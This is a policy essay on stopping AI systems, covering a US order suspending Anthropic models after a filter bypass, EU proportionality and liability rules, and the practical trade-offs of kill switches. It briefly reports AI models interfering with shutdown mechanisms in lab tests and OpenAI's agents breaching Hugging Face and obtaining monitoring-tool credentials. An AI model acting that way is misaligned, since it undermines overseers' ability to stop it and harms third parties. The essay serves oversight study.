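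On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

### Two accounts of the evidence

The fullest statement of the government's case came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that, according to Sacks, a credible partner had shown that the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work. Sacks said that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort.

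Journalists who saw the letter describe its reasoning differently. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reports that Lutnick feared use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Bloomberg, in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions but cited laws about that kind of danger. Both accounts can be right if the letter named a danger without giving facts to show it was likely.

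Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence. It said the bypass had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The US government had helped to test Fable's safeguards before release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had also approved the launch.

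When the ban ended, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models had found the same flaws. It also disclosed that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail its first statement had left out. It said every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5.

Outside specialists mostly sided with the company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm, read Amazon's report and concluded that it should never have led to export controls. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, describes her as the only outside expert known to have seen the report.

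On the public evidence, the order looks unnecessary, or at least far broader than the finding justified. That judgement is provisional because Anthropic ran the comparisons itself and the government has not published its evidence. Officials also had some reason for caution, since Anthropic had been warning for months about the hacking abilities of its Mythos models.

Part of the problem is that nobody had agreed on how to measure the seriousness of a bypass. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much work an attack still needs, and how easily others could find the technique. The June bypass would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. But an independent body needs to apply the scale, because the companies writing it would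 be judged by it. One candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested Fable's old and new safeguards.

### Proportionality under EU law

A European authority that made such an order would have to show that it was proportionate. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16, and Article 52 allows limits on Charter rights only if a law provides for them and they are proportionate. Courts usually ask three questions:

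- Suitable: can the measure help to achieve a legitimate aim?
- Necessary: would a milder measure work as well?
- Balanced: is the burden out of proportion to the benefit?

The authority does not need proof that harm has occurred. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the EU's General Court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although the science was incomplete, but held that a precaution cannot rest on a purely hypothetical risk. A supervisor could therefore act against an AI loan agent because of a suspicious pattern in its refusals, but not because agents in general might discriminate.

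Suppose the agent that refuses applicants from one ethnic minority twice as often as comparable applicants makes 200 wrongful refusals a day as a result. The supervisor could consider three orders.

**Throttling the agent to 1,000 applications a day** would still leave 20 wrongful refusals a day if the mix of applicants stays the same, while 9,000 people a day waited. Throttling alone therefore barely serves the aim. It would do much better if clerks checked every remaining decision, which would take 50 staff hours a day at three minutes each. A throttle makes sense when it slows the agent to a speed that people can supervise.

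Suspending the agent at this bank would end its wrongful refusals at once, so the measure is clearly suitable. Whether it is necessary depends on the bank's staff. The supervisor could instead let the agent go on approving loans and require a clerk to decide every case it would refuse. Deciding about 5,000 cases a day would take 250 hours, so the bank would need more than thirty full-time clerks. If it could find them, suspension would be excessive. If it couldn't, suspension would probably pass the proportionality test, at least for a short time. After a week the order would have delayed 70,000 applicants, so an open-ended suspension is harder to justify than one with an early review.

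Only the Commission could request a recall of the underlying model, and on evidence from one bank a recall would almost certainly be disproportionate. The pattern might come from the vendor's instructions or the bank's own lending records, in which case the recall would remove the wrong part. It would also halt every other product built on the model, and suspending one agent is a milder way to protect this bank's applicants. The case would be stronger if banks with different vendors all showed the same pattern and the model company could not correct it. Even then, the Commission should first consider restricting the model's use in lending.

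The June order would have been hardest to justify on the second question. Anthropic's new filter, a much milder remedy than withdrawal, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter did not exist on 12 June, so the government could reply that no milder remedy was available that day. That reply is weaker for Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately released it with fewer safeguards to a vetted group, so a way round Fable's filters gave little new reason to withdraw Mythos 5.

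### What safeguards a stop order needs

Article 94 of the AI Act covers the procedural rights of companies that provide general-purpose models. It is very short, because it borrows Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. Article 79 of the AI Act applies the same rules to orders against AI systems. Together with the Charter and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, they supply most of what a fair stop order needs:

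| Safeguard | Where EU law supplies it | Weak point for stopping AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Article 18; for the Commission, also Treaty Article 296 and Charter Article 41 | The users who lose a service have no clear right to receive them |
| A hearing | Article 18: at least ten working days beforehand, or as soon as possible afterwards if the matter is urgent | No fixed deadline for the later hearing |
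| Court review | Charter Article 47; Treaty Article 263 for acts of the Commission | Firms that depend on a model may be unable to sue |
| Interim relief | Treaty Articles 278 and 279; national courts for national orders | Lost income is rarely enough |
| Time limits | Article 79 for the firm's response; two months to challenge the Commission in court | The order has no automatic expiry date |
| Conditions for restarting | None stated; the general duty of proportionality | The firm may not know what it has to fix |

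A challenge to a Commission measure does not suspend it. The firm must ask the court for interim relief and show that it has a serious case, that waiting would cause grave and irreparable harm, and that its interests outweigh the public's. Judges usually regard lost money as repairable, since damages can replace it, unless the loss threatens the company's survival. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would struggle to meet that test after losing two products for a fortnight, but a small vendor whose only product was the loan agent might succeed. In urgent cases the court's president can suspend a measure provisionally before the Commission has replied.

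The bank would be in a worse position if the Commission had the model withdrawn. To challenge a measure addressed to the model company, the bank would have to show that it was individually affected, which is very difficult for one customer among thousands. In practice, the bank would depend on the model company to go to court.

The EU's 2008 market surveillance regulation required authorities to withdraw or amend a restriction promptly once the firm showed that it had taken effective action. Article 18 of the newer regulation does not include this rule. A supervisor who kept the loan agent off after the vendor had corrected it would still breach the principle of proportionality, but the vendor would have to rely on that principle rather than a specific rule. Legislators could easily restore the old rule.

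### Speed and fair procedure

A discriminatory loan agent would handle 140,000 applications in ten working days, or two weeks. Article 18 addresses this with an exception for urgent cases, in which the authority acts first, hears the firm afterwards and then promptly reviews its decision.

A full hearing before the June ban would not have been a good solution either. Ten working days from 12 June would have run to the end of the month, about as long as the ban lasted. If the bypass had been as serious as Sacks claimed, attackers could have used it throughout the hearing. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a transparent and fair process. Even thezvi, who thought the claims about the bypass were baseless, wants the White House to be able to demand a withdrawal and to receive some deference in an emergency.

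Procedural rules could have helped more after the order was issued. With written reasons, Anthropic would have known on the first evening what it had to answer. If the order had been set to lapse after 72 hours unless the government justified it again, the government would have had to present its evidence on Monday 15 June, the day Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington. An independent laboratory could probably have run the comparison with older models within days, because the test needed only the Amazon report and access to public models. If the results had matched Anthropic's, the ban might have ended or narrowed about two weeks sooner. The government might also have renewed the ban, but it would have done so on a record that a court could examine.

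American law offered little of this. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department most likely relied on its power to impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation, which it had used before to block sales of advanced chips. Nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before. It is doubtful that they cover such access, because users of Fable 5 send requests to Anthropic's servers and never receive the model's weights. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The 2018 statute behind the order also exempts the department's decisions from the general law on court review of federal agencies, so Anthropic would have had to challenge the order on other grounds, such as constitutional ones, while its models stayed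 offline.

A reasonable compromise is to require more evidence for longer or broader orders. An alarm and a plausible account of the harm could justify holding one bank's payments for a day. Keeping the whole agent off for a month should require tested evidence and a hearing, and withdrawing a model from every customer should require even more. Because most alarms are false, the first decision will often be wrong, so reviewing it quickly matters more than making it perfect.

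### Paying for a late stop or a needless one

A bank that suspends its agent too late can owe money to the people the agent harmed. EU equality law requires member states to provide effective penalties for ethnic discrimination in services such as lending, and these may include compensation. Claims that depend on fault mostly fall under national law, because the Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. If the complaints desk finds the pattern on 6 March and the bank suspends the agent on 13 March, another 1,400 people will have been wrongly refused, and the desk's emails will show that the bank knew. The duty to suspend without undue delay would help those people argue that the bank was at fault.

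If the vendor halted the agent at thirty banks for four hours over a false alarm, and each bank lost €33,000, the total loss would be about €1 million. A vendor that had to repay this would hesitate to stop the agent, although prompt stops mainly benefit loan applicants, who have no contract with the vendor. The contract should therefore excuse a stop made in good faith on recorded evidence, but not one that the vendor uses to win a fee dispute or continues after the alarm is shown to be false.

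Firms rarely recover much from a public authority. Under EU law they must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects them, actual damage and a direct link between the two. In 2009 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for denying the French manufacturer Schneider Electric a fair hearing in a merger case, but awarded only the cost of taking part in the reopened procedure, not the much larger loss on the business Schneider had sold. The same test makes it hard for victims to sue a supervisor that stopped an agent too late. An authority that fears neither claim can decide on the merits, but firms bear the losses from its mistakes, which is another reason for quick review.

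### Does an off switch extend the maker's control?

The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for defects without proof of fault, but normally avoid liability if the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was still within their control. A vendor might therefore worry that keeping an off switch would extend its control, and therefore its liability, for as long as the switch worked.

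The worry seems mostly misplaced. Under the directive, a manufacturer has control if it carries out or authorises changes to the product, or can supply updates. These criteria do not include the power to shut a product down. A vendor that can disable its agent remotely can usually update it too, so it would have control even without the switch. The switch could make a difference for a product that can receive a shutdown signal but no updates, and a court would have to decide whether the signal counts as a change to the product.

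Leaving the switch out is probably riskier than including it. A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Once the AI Act's stop-button duty applies, a high-risk medical system without a workable stop could be presumed defective after it injured someone. Courts can also consider a recall when judging whether a product was defective, so a manufacturer might hesitate to order one. But if the product injured more people, the manufacturer would face more claims.

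The directive does little for the loan agent's victims. It covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of personal data files, but not discrimination or purely financial loss by themselves. A refused borrower would have to use equality law or national law.

### The privacy cost of monitoring

Deciding to stop an AI system requires evidence, much of which is what people typed. Anthropic required business customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could detect and study attempts to get round the filters. It acknowledged that this had real downsides with customers. For the loan agent, 30 days of records would cover 300,000 applications. From December 2027 the AI Act will require the vendor to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, which would cover about 1.8 million applications from one bank alone. The logs may reveal applicants'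 divorces, debts and illnesses.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. How much they need depends on the fault they are trying to detect. A circuit breaker on hourly payments needs one number an hour and no names. A monitor that reads the agent's working text, as OpenAI's does, has access to everything the applicants wrote. Detecting discrimination may require the most sensitive data, since comparing refusal rates between ethnic groups means knowing or estimating each applicant's ethnicity. The AI Act allows providers to process such data under strict conditions to find and correct bias.

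The bank could reduce the intrusion by using software to monitor totals and opening individual files only after an alarm. It could also replace names with codes, and delete routine text early while keeping decisions and dates for longer. Some faults would then be harder to investigate. If a pattern took four months to emerge, the bank might have proof that the agent refused too many people but no text to explain why. Staff could still suspend the agent on that evidence, but they would find it harder to say what must change before it restarts.

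### Can officials abuse the power to stop?

Frazier and Klaassen cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. That fear creates demand for a kill switch, but they criticise such proposals as vague. An official could exploit the vagueness to punish a company that had displeased the government, or to favour its competitors.

After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply chain risk in March. Brown (2026), in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, writes that the June order looked like payback. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein notes reports that officials had no plans to control rival models with similar abilities.

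Other facts make it less likely that the government meant to punish Anthropic. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's investors, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks. It also put pressure on OpenAI. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved. Anthropic did not accuse the government of retaliation. The public record does not settle the government's motive, which a rule requiring written reasons would have helped to show.

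Even an official with good motives gains leverage from such a power. As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models, staff to work beside government testers and computing capacity for government research. Some of these may be good ideas, but the company made the promises around the time it needed permission to sell its main products. OpenAI gave way without an order, so a court had nothing to review. OpenAI said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The newsletter Nonzero argues that as AI grows more capable, such authority over models will make it easier for presidents to abuse executive power.

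Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act reply that its response is graduated. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says officials would restrict a system first and shut it down only if nothing less would work, and compares this with orders to take contaminated food off the shelves. The comparison is fair about the need for such powers but less reassuring about abuse, because laboratories have established tests for contaminated food, while in June there was no agreed test for a dangerous bypass. The office also cites polling in which 86 per cent of voters support requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability, but those voters may not support letting a minister give the order.

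The lack of a kill switch law did not protect Anthropic, because the Commerce Department used its old export-control power, which has few limits. A statute with a defined trigger, written reasons and court review would be harder to abuse. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process if it is going to treat models as national-security assets. But the AI Kill Switch Act would add a new power without removing the old one. For the new limits to protect anyone, Congress would also have to stop officials from using export controls to bypass them.

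## Safety trade-offs: when a stop fails or causes harm

An AI system can keep running despite a lawful stop order, and a stop that works can harm people who rely on the system. The two problems often have the same cause. Backup servers, spare copies and second suppliers keep a service available both when something breaks and when somebody wants to shut it down.

### Copies that keep running

If the vendor runs ten copies of the loan agent in three cloud regions and an engineer shuts down nine, the bank may notice no difference, because the tenth takes over the work. A national order has the same weakness because, as A-Team Insight points out, it may reach one part of a system while the backup or the software that manages it is in another country. The vendor therefore needs a control that every copy depends on. For payments, the bank's key is such a control, because revoking it stops every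 copy from paying out.

Copies of an openly published model have no shared control that could stop them all. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI now runs on phones, laptops and company networks, and "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". If a fraudster uses an open model to write false loan applications, ordering its developer to shut it down will achieve very little, but the bank can still refuse the applications.

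Even a complete shutdown does not undo what the agent has already done. Perez imagines an agent that sells an investor's holdings faster than the investor can read the confirmations. Reversing a completed trade is slow and expensive.

In laboratory tests, some AI models have interfered with mechanisms meant to shut them down, so a stop is more dependable if it works through something the model cannot influence, such as an access key that a bank using the model can revoke.

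### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had the authority and the means to halt an evaluation two weeks before its agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, so missing technology explains little of what went wrong. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff on call traced the activity to the agents and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Halting the evaluation that day might not have prevented the breach, because agents in other runs could have carried on.

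People misread alarms in older industries too. In 2014, pressure alarms sounded in the control room of a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, as a toxic chemical built up. Staff attributed them to a long-standing problem with condensed water, and four workers died. Clear rules do not guarantee that people will stop, either. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach becomes unstable, but Perez cites research finding that they do so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches.

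Hugging Face detected the July breach and stopped it on its own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring software uses a language model to separate real threats from routine noise, and that several signals together revealed the intruder. Staff revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines without knowing whose agents they were dealing with. But they could protect only Hugging Face's systems, and the agents remained active on OpenAI's network until OpenAI acted on 20 July.

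Tracing the source took a week from the end of the breach on 13 July, and was partly luck. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data. After its monitoring raised a separate alarm on 19 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials its investigators had found. The programmer Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. The two companies then realised they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

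Shutting everything down took longer still. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using that family of experimental models had stopped. OpenAI then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after identifying the source. It had missed this version even though it owned the model, controlled the research network and badly wanted the system off. A bank that has to go through a vendor, a model company and a cloud host should expect to miss one too, so it should keep watching for activity after everyone reports that the system is off.

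### Services that fail together

If a stop reaches every copy of a model, every customer loses it at once. Suppose thirty banks, each handling 10,000 applications a day, rely on the same model and the model company withdraws it. At three minutes per application, clerks would need 15,000 hours, or nearly 1,900 working shifts, to process one day's applications by hand, and the banks would all be looking for temporary staff at the same time. Each bank might have a sensible plan to switch to a rival model, but the plans could all fail together if they named the same rival.

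In ITPro, Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio warns that suddenly losing a model could disrupt work, and that a kill switch could cause economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, thinks smaller companies are more exposed because large ones can afford a wider range of models. Both work for companies that sell security products, but their reasoning is sound. A large bank can survive two weeks without its AI loan agent more easily than a small broker whose whole business depends on one.

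California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers, before a shutdown, to take into account the risk that it "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure". A court could then have checked whether a developer had considered that risk, but the clause set no limit on disruption and did not require anyone to keep an essential service going. Perez found only one other proposal that weighs the harm from stopping a system, the American AI Kill Switch Act.

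The developer might not have known what it was disrupting either. A hospital may buy its software from a firm whose own supplier uses the model. Lawmakers could make the clause more useful by requiring hospitals and utilities to tell their suppliers which services cannot stop. These lists would have to stay confidential, because an attacker could use them to choose which model to disable.

### Work left in a dangerous state

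Stopping a chemical plant abruptly can be dangerous. A refinery, for example, holds material that is hot, under pressure or partway through a reaction, and cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, with several layers of protection. An operator first responds to an alarm. If a reading still passes a set limit, an automatic system of sensors and valves brings the process to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical barriers provide further protection if that system does not contain the hazard. Under American workplace law, even a court that halts an operation because of imminent danger must let the firm shut down "in a safe and orderly manner".

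An AI agent needs an orderly stop if halting it halfway is worse than either letting it finish or never starting it. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to move 200,000 patient records to a new system, and someone halts it after 80,000. Doctors now have to check two systems, and a record caught in transfer may be complete in neither. An orderly stop would let the agent finish the record it was moving and note where it stopped. But if the agent is corrupting the records, an immediate halt is better.

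Stopping one part can also turn off a safeguard somewhere else. On the night of 5 July 2013, a fire broke out on the locomotive of an oil train parked above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Firefighters shut off the locomotive's fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. That left no engine running to supply the air brakes, and the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Canada's regulator responded with rules on how crews must secure a stopped train.

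The loan agent could fail in the same way. Suppose a separate fraud check uses the same model as the agent, and the vendor's program treats an unanswered check as a pass. If the model company cuts off the model, loans that the agent has already approved will go out unchecked. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, required the opposite. A driver who ran over a warning charge on the track had to stop, then go forward cautiously, and if no further signal followed, he had to treat that as a danger signal. A program that held every unchecked loan would follow the same rule, but every brief network fault would then delay honest borrowers.

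### The switch as a target

An attacker might want to disable a stop mechanism or trigger it. In 2017, investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The more systems one switch controls, the more attractive a target it becomes. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* recalls a 2010 proposal for an American "internet kill switch", which failed partly because critics feared that it would create a single point of failure.

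Authentication can keep a stranger from ordering a stop, and Perez would also check whether the person is authorized to order that particular intervention. These checks should be out of the agent's reach. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool, and if that tool had also controlled the shutdown, the agents might have been able to interfere with it.

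A password proves only that somebody has the password, who may be a thief or a disgruntled employee. Requiring two people to agree reduces that danger but makes a genuine stop harder. Suppose five managers can stop the loan agent, and at three in the morning each has an even chance of answering the phone:

| Managers who must agree | Chance of reaching enough of them at night |
|---|---|
| One | 97% |
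| Two | 81% |
| Three | 50% |

The bank could let any one manager stop the agent and require two to restart it. A malicious manager could then make the bank lose a few hours' business, which it can withstand. An agent that controls a city's water supply may need two people to approve a stop as well, because a needless halt could do as much harm as a fault in the agent.

Strict authentication can also shut out the person best placed to act. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. A button that anyone can press would solve this, but it would also invite misuse. The British train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. A delay like that would be acceptable for an oven, but an unprotected button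 on a bank's website would let any annoyed customer stop a loan agent from lending.

Someone can deliberately trip a circuit breaker without a password. If the bank holds payments once they pass €1.5 million an hour, an attacker could reach that limit with about 180 extra applications an hour, assuming the agent approved half of them. The bank could make this harder by setting smaller limits for each group of applicants or each website that sends them, so that a surge from one source delays only that source's loans.

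### Would a legal requirement make firms careless?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, thinks a mandatory kill switch could weaken safety. He argues in Reason that firms would all aim for the lowest standard the law accepts instead of competing to be safer, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety".

Knight Capital's 2012 losses lend this some support. American rules already required firms like Knight to control the risks of automated trading, but Knight had not connected the account's limit to the system that sent the orders. An AI company could similarly install a shutdown function to satisfy a regulator and never find out whether it worked.

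But Thierer's argument also assumes that firms now compete on their ability to stop their systems, and there is little sign of that. Perez examined the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none commits the company to building in a way to interrupt its models, or provides for halting a model that is already running. The policies deal mainly with delaying development or release. Microsoft's 2022 standard is more specific. It requires developers to describe how they would turn features off and how long the change would take to reach every installation, but it assumes that the ability exists and does not require anyone to build it.

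Firms that use AI seem no better prepared. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey in which 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60 per cent. The company sells security software, so the figure may overstate the problem. Still, most firms do not run such tests, so a legal minimum can hardly make them complacent about testing.

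Guccione expects a requirement to help because customers could check the controls instead of trusting the supplier's claims. Barlet adds that clear standards make firms more willing to invest. Both are predictions. OpenAI started work on automated shutdown after July although no law required it to, which suggests that a frightening incident can have the same effect. But relying on incidents means that someone has to suffer one before firms act.

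Thierer's false baseline is likely if the law requires firms to prove only that they have a shutdown function. If firms must time a real shutdown and publish the result, they can still compete on that result, as carmakers do on crash-test ratings. Even then, a bank might cut its weekend staff because its vendor had a good score.

Thierer also compares the bill with American drone rules, which he blames for the country's lack of a commercial drone industry. That comparison is weaker, because the rules he describes require operators to get approval before they fly, while the AI Kill Switch Act would not require a firm to get approval before releasing a model. His point that American law does not govern Chinese systems is stronger.

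### Partial stops and rehearsals

A partial stop limits the disruption to the faulty part of the system. The bank might hold payments to new borrowers, or stop only the agent that scores applications. To do this quickly, it has to know in advance which programs depend on which, who is responsible for each and how to isolate them. A-Team Insight warns that without this preparation, operators and authorities may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling unrelated services.

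A partial stop can also miss the fault. Suppose stopping only the scoring agent costs the bank nothing and works four times in five. If it fails, staff find out after an hour and stop everything, which always works and costs the €33,000 of the earlier example. Let H be the harm the fault does in an hour. Trying the partial stop first is cheaper on average if

0.2 × (H + €33,000) < €33,000, or H < €132,000.

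A fraud that takes €100,000 an hour would therefore justify trying the partial stop first, but one that takes €200,000 would not. The bank should set this threshold before an incident, counting the harm to applicants as well as its own losses.

Staff discover many gaps in a shutdown plan only by practising it. Stopping the live loan agent for half an hour would delay about 200 applicants and cost roughly €4,000, if each delay costs €20 in lost business. Four such drills a year would cost about half as much as one needless four-hour stop. Practising on a test copy is cheaper, but staff would not learn that nobody answers the vendor's emergency number on Sundays, or that another department's software relies on the agent.

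An announced drill tests whether staff can carry out a stop, but not whether they would decide to. The staff at OpenAI and at La Porte had to interpret an ambiguous signal while work was going on. A better exercise would give the person on call a realistic alarm, without saying whether it was real, and record what they did. But if drills are too frequent, staff may mistake a real alarm for another drill.

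### Manual fallbacks and a second supplier

Keeping people ready to take over is expensive. To process 1,000 applications a day by hand, a tenth of the usual number, the bank would need 50 hours of clerks' time, which at €30 an hour would cost about €550,000 a year. The clerks would save about €20,000 of business each day the agent was off, so a team with no other work would pay for itself only if the agent were off for at least about 27 days a year.

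The trade-off improves if the clerks check a tenth of the agent's decisions on ordinary days, because they would stay in practice and might notice faults that the automatic monitoring missed. A hospital should weigh a stop differently, because patients who need treatment cannot wait until the agent is running again.

A second supplier can replace much more of the lost capacity. Hugging Face needed one during the July attack, when it wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. It first tried leading models run by other companies, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an openly published Chinese model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, concludes that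 firms should test such a model before they need it, rather than rely on asking a supplier for an exemption during an emergency.

Hugging Face's copy of GLM-5.2 was a good fallback because no developer could have cut it off, but nobody could remotely shut down an attacker's copy either.

For the loan agent, a second model would need its own tests for errors and discrimination, repeated whenever either model changed. It might also approve people whom the first model refused, so an applicant's chances could depend on which supplier's model was in use that day. The bank could keep the second model ready by sending it 500 applications a day, but a second company would then receive applicants' financial details.

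The bank also has to decide when the program may switch to the second model. Automatic switching is useful when the first supplier has a technical failure, but it could be dangerous after a deliberate stop, because the second model would receive the same faulty instructions and bad data. It is safer for the program to wait until a member of staff has confirmed why the first model stopped responding, though an ordinary failure overnight may then halt lending until someone can check.
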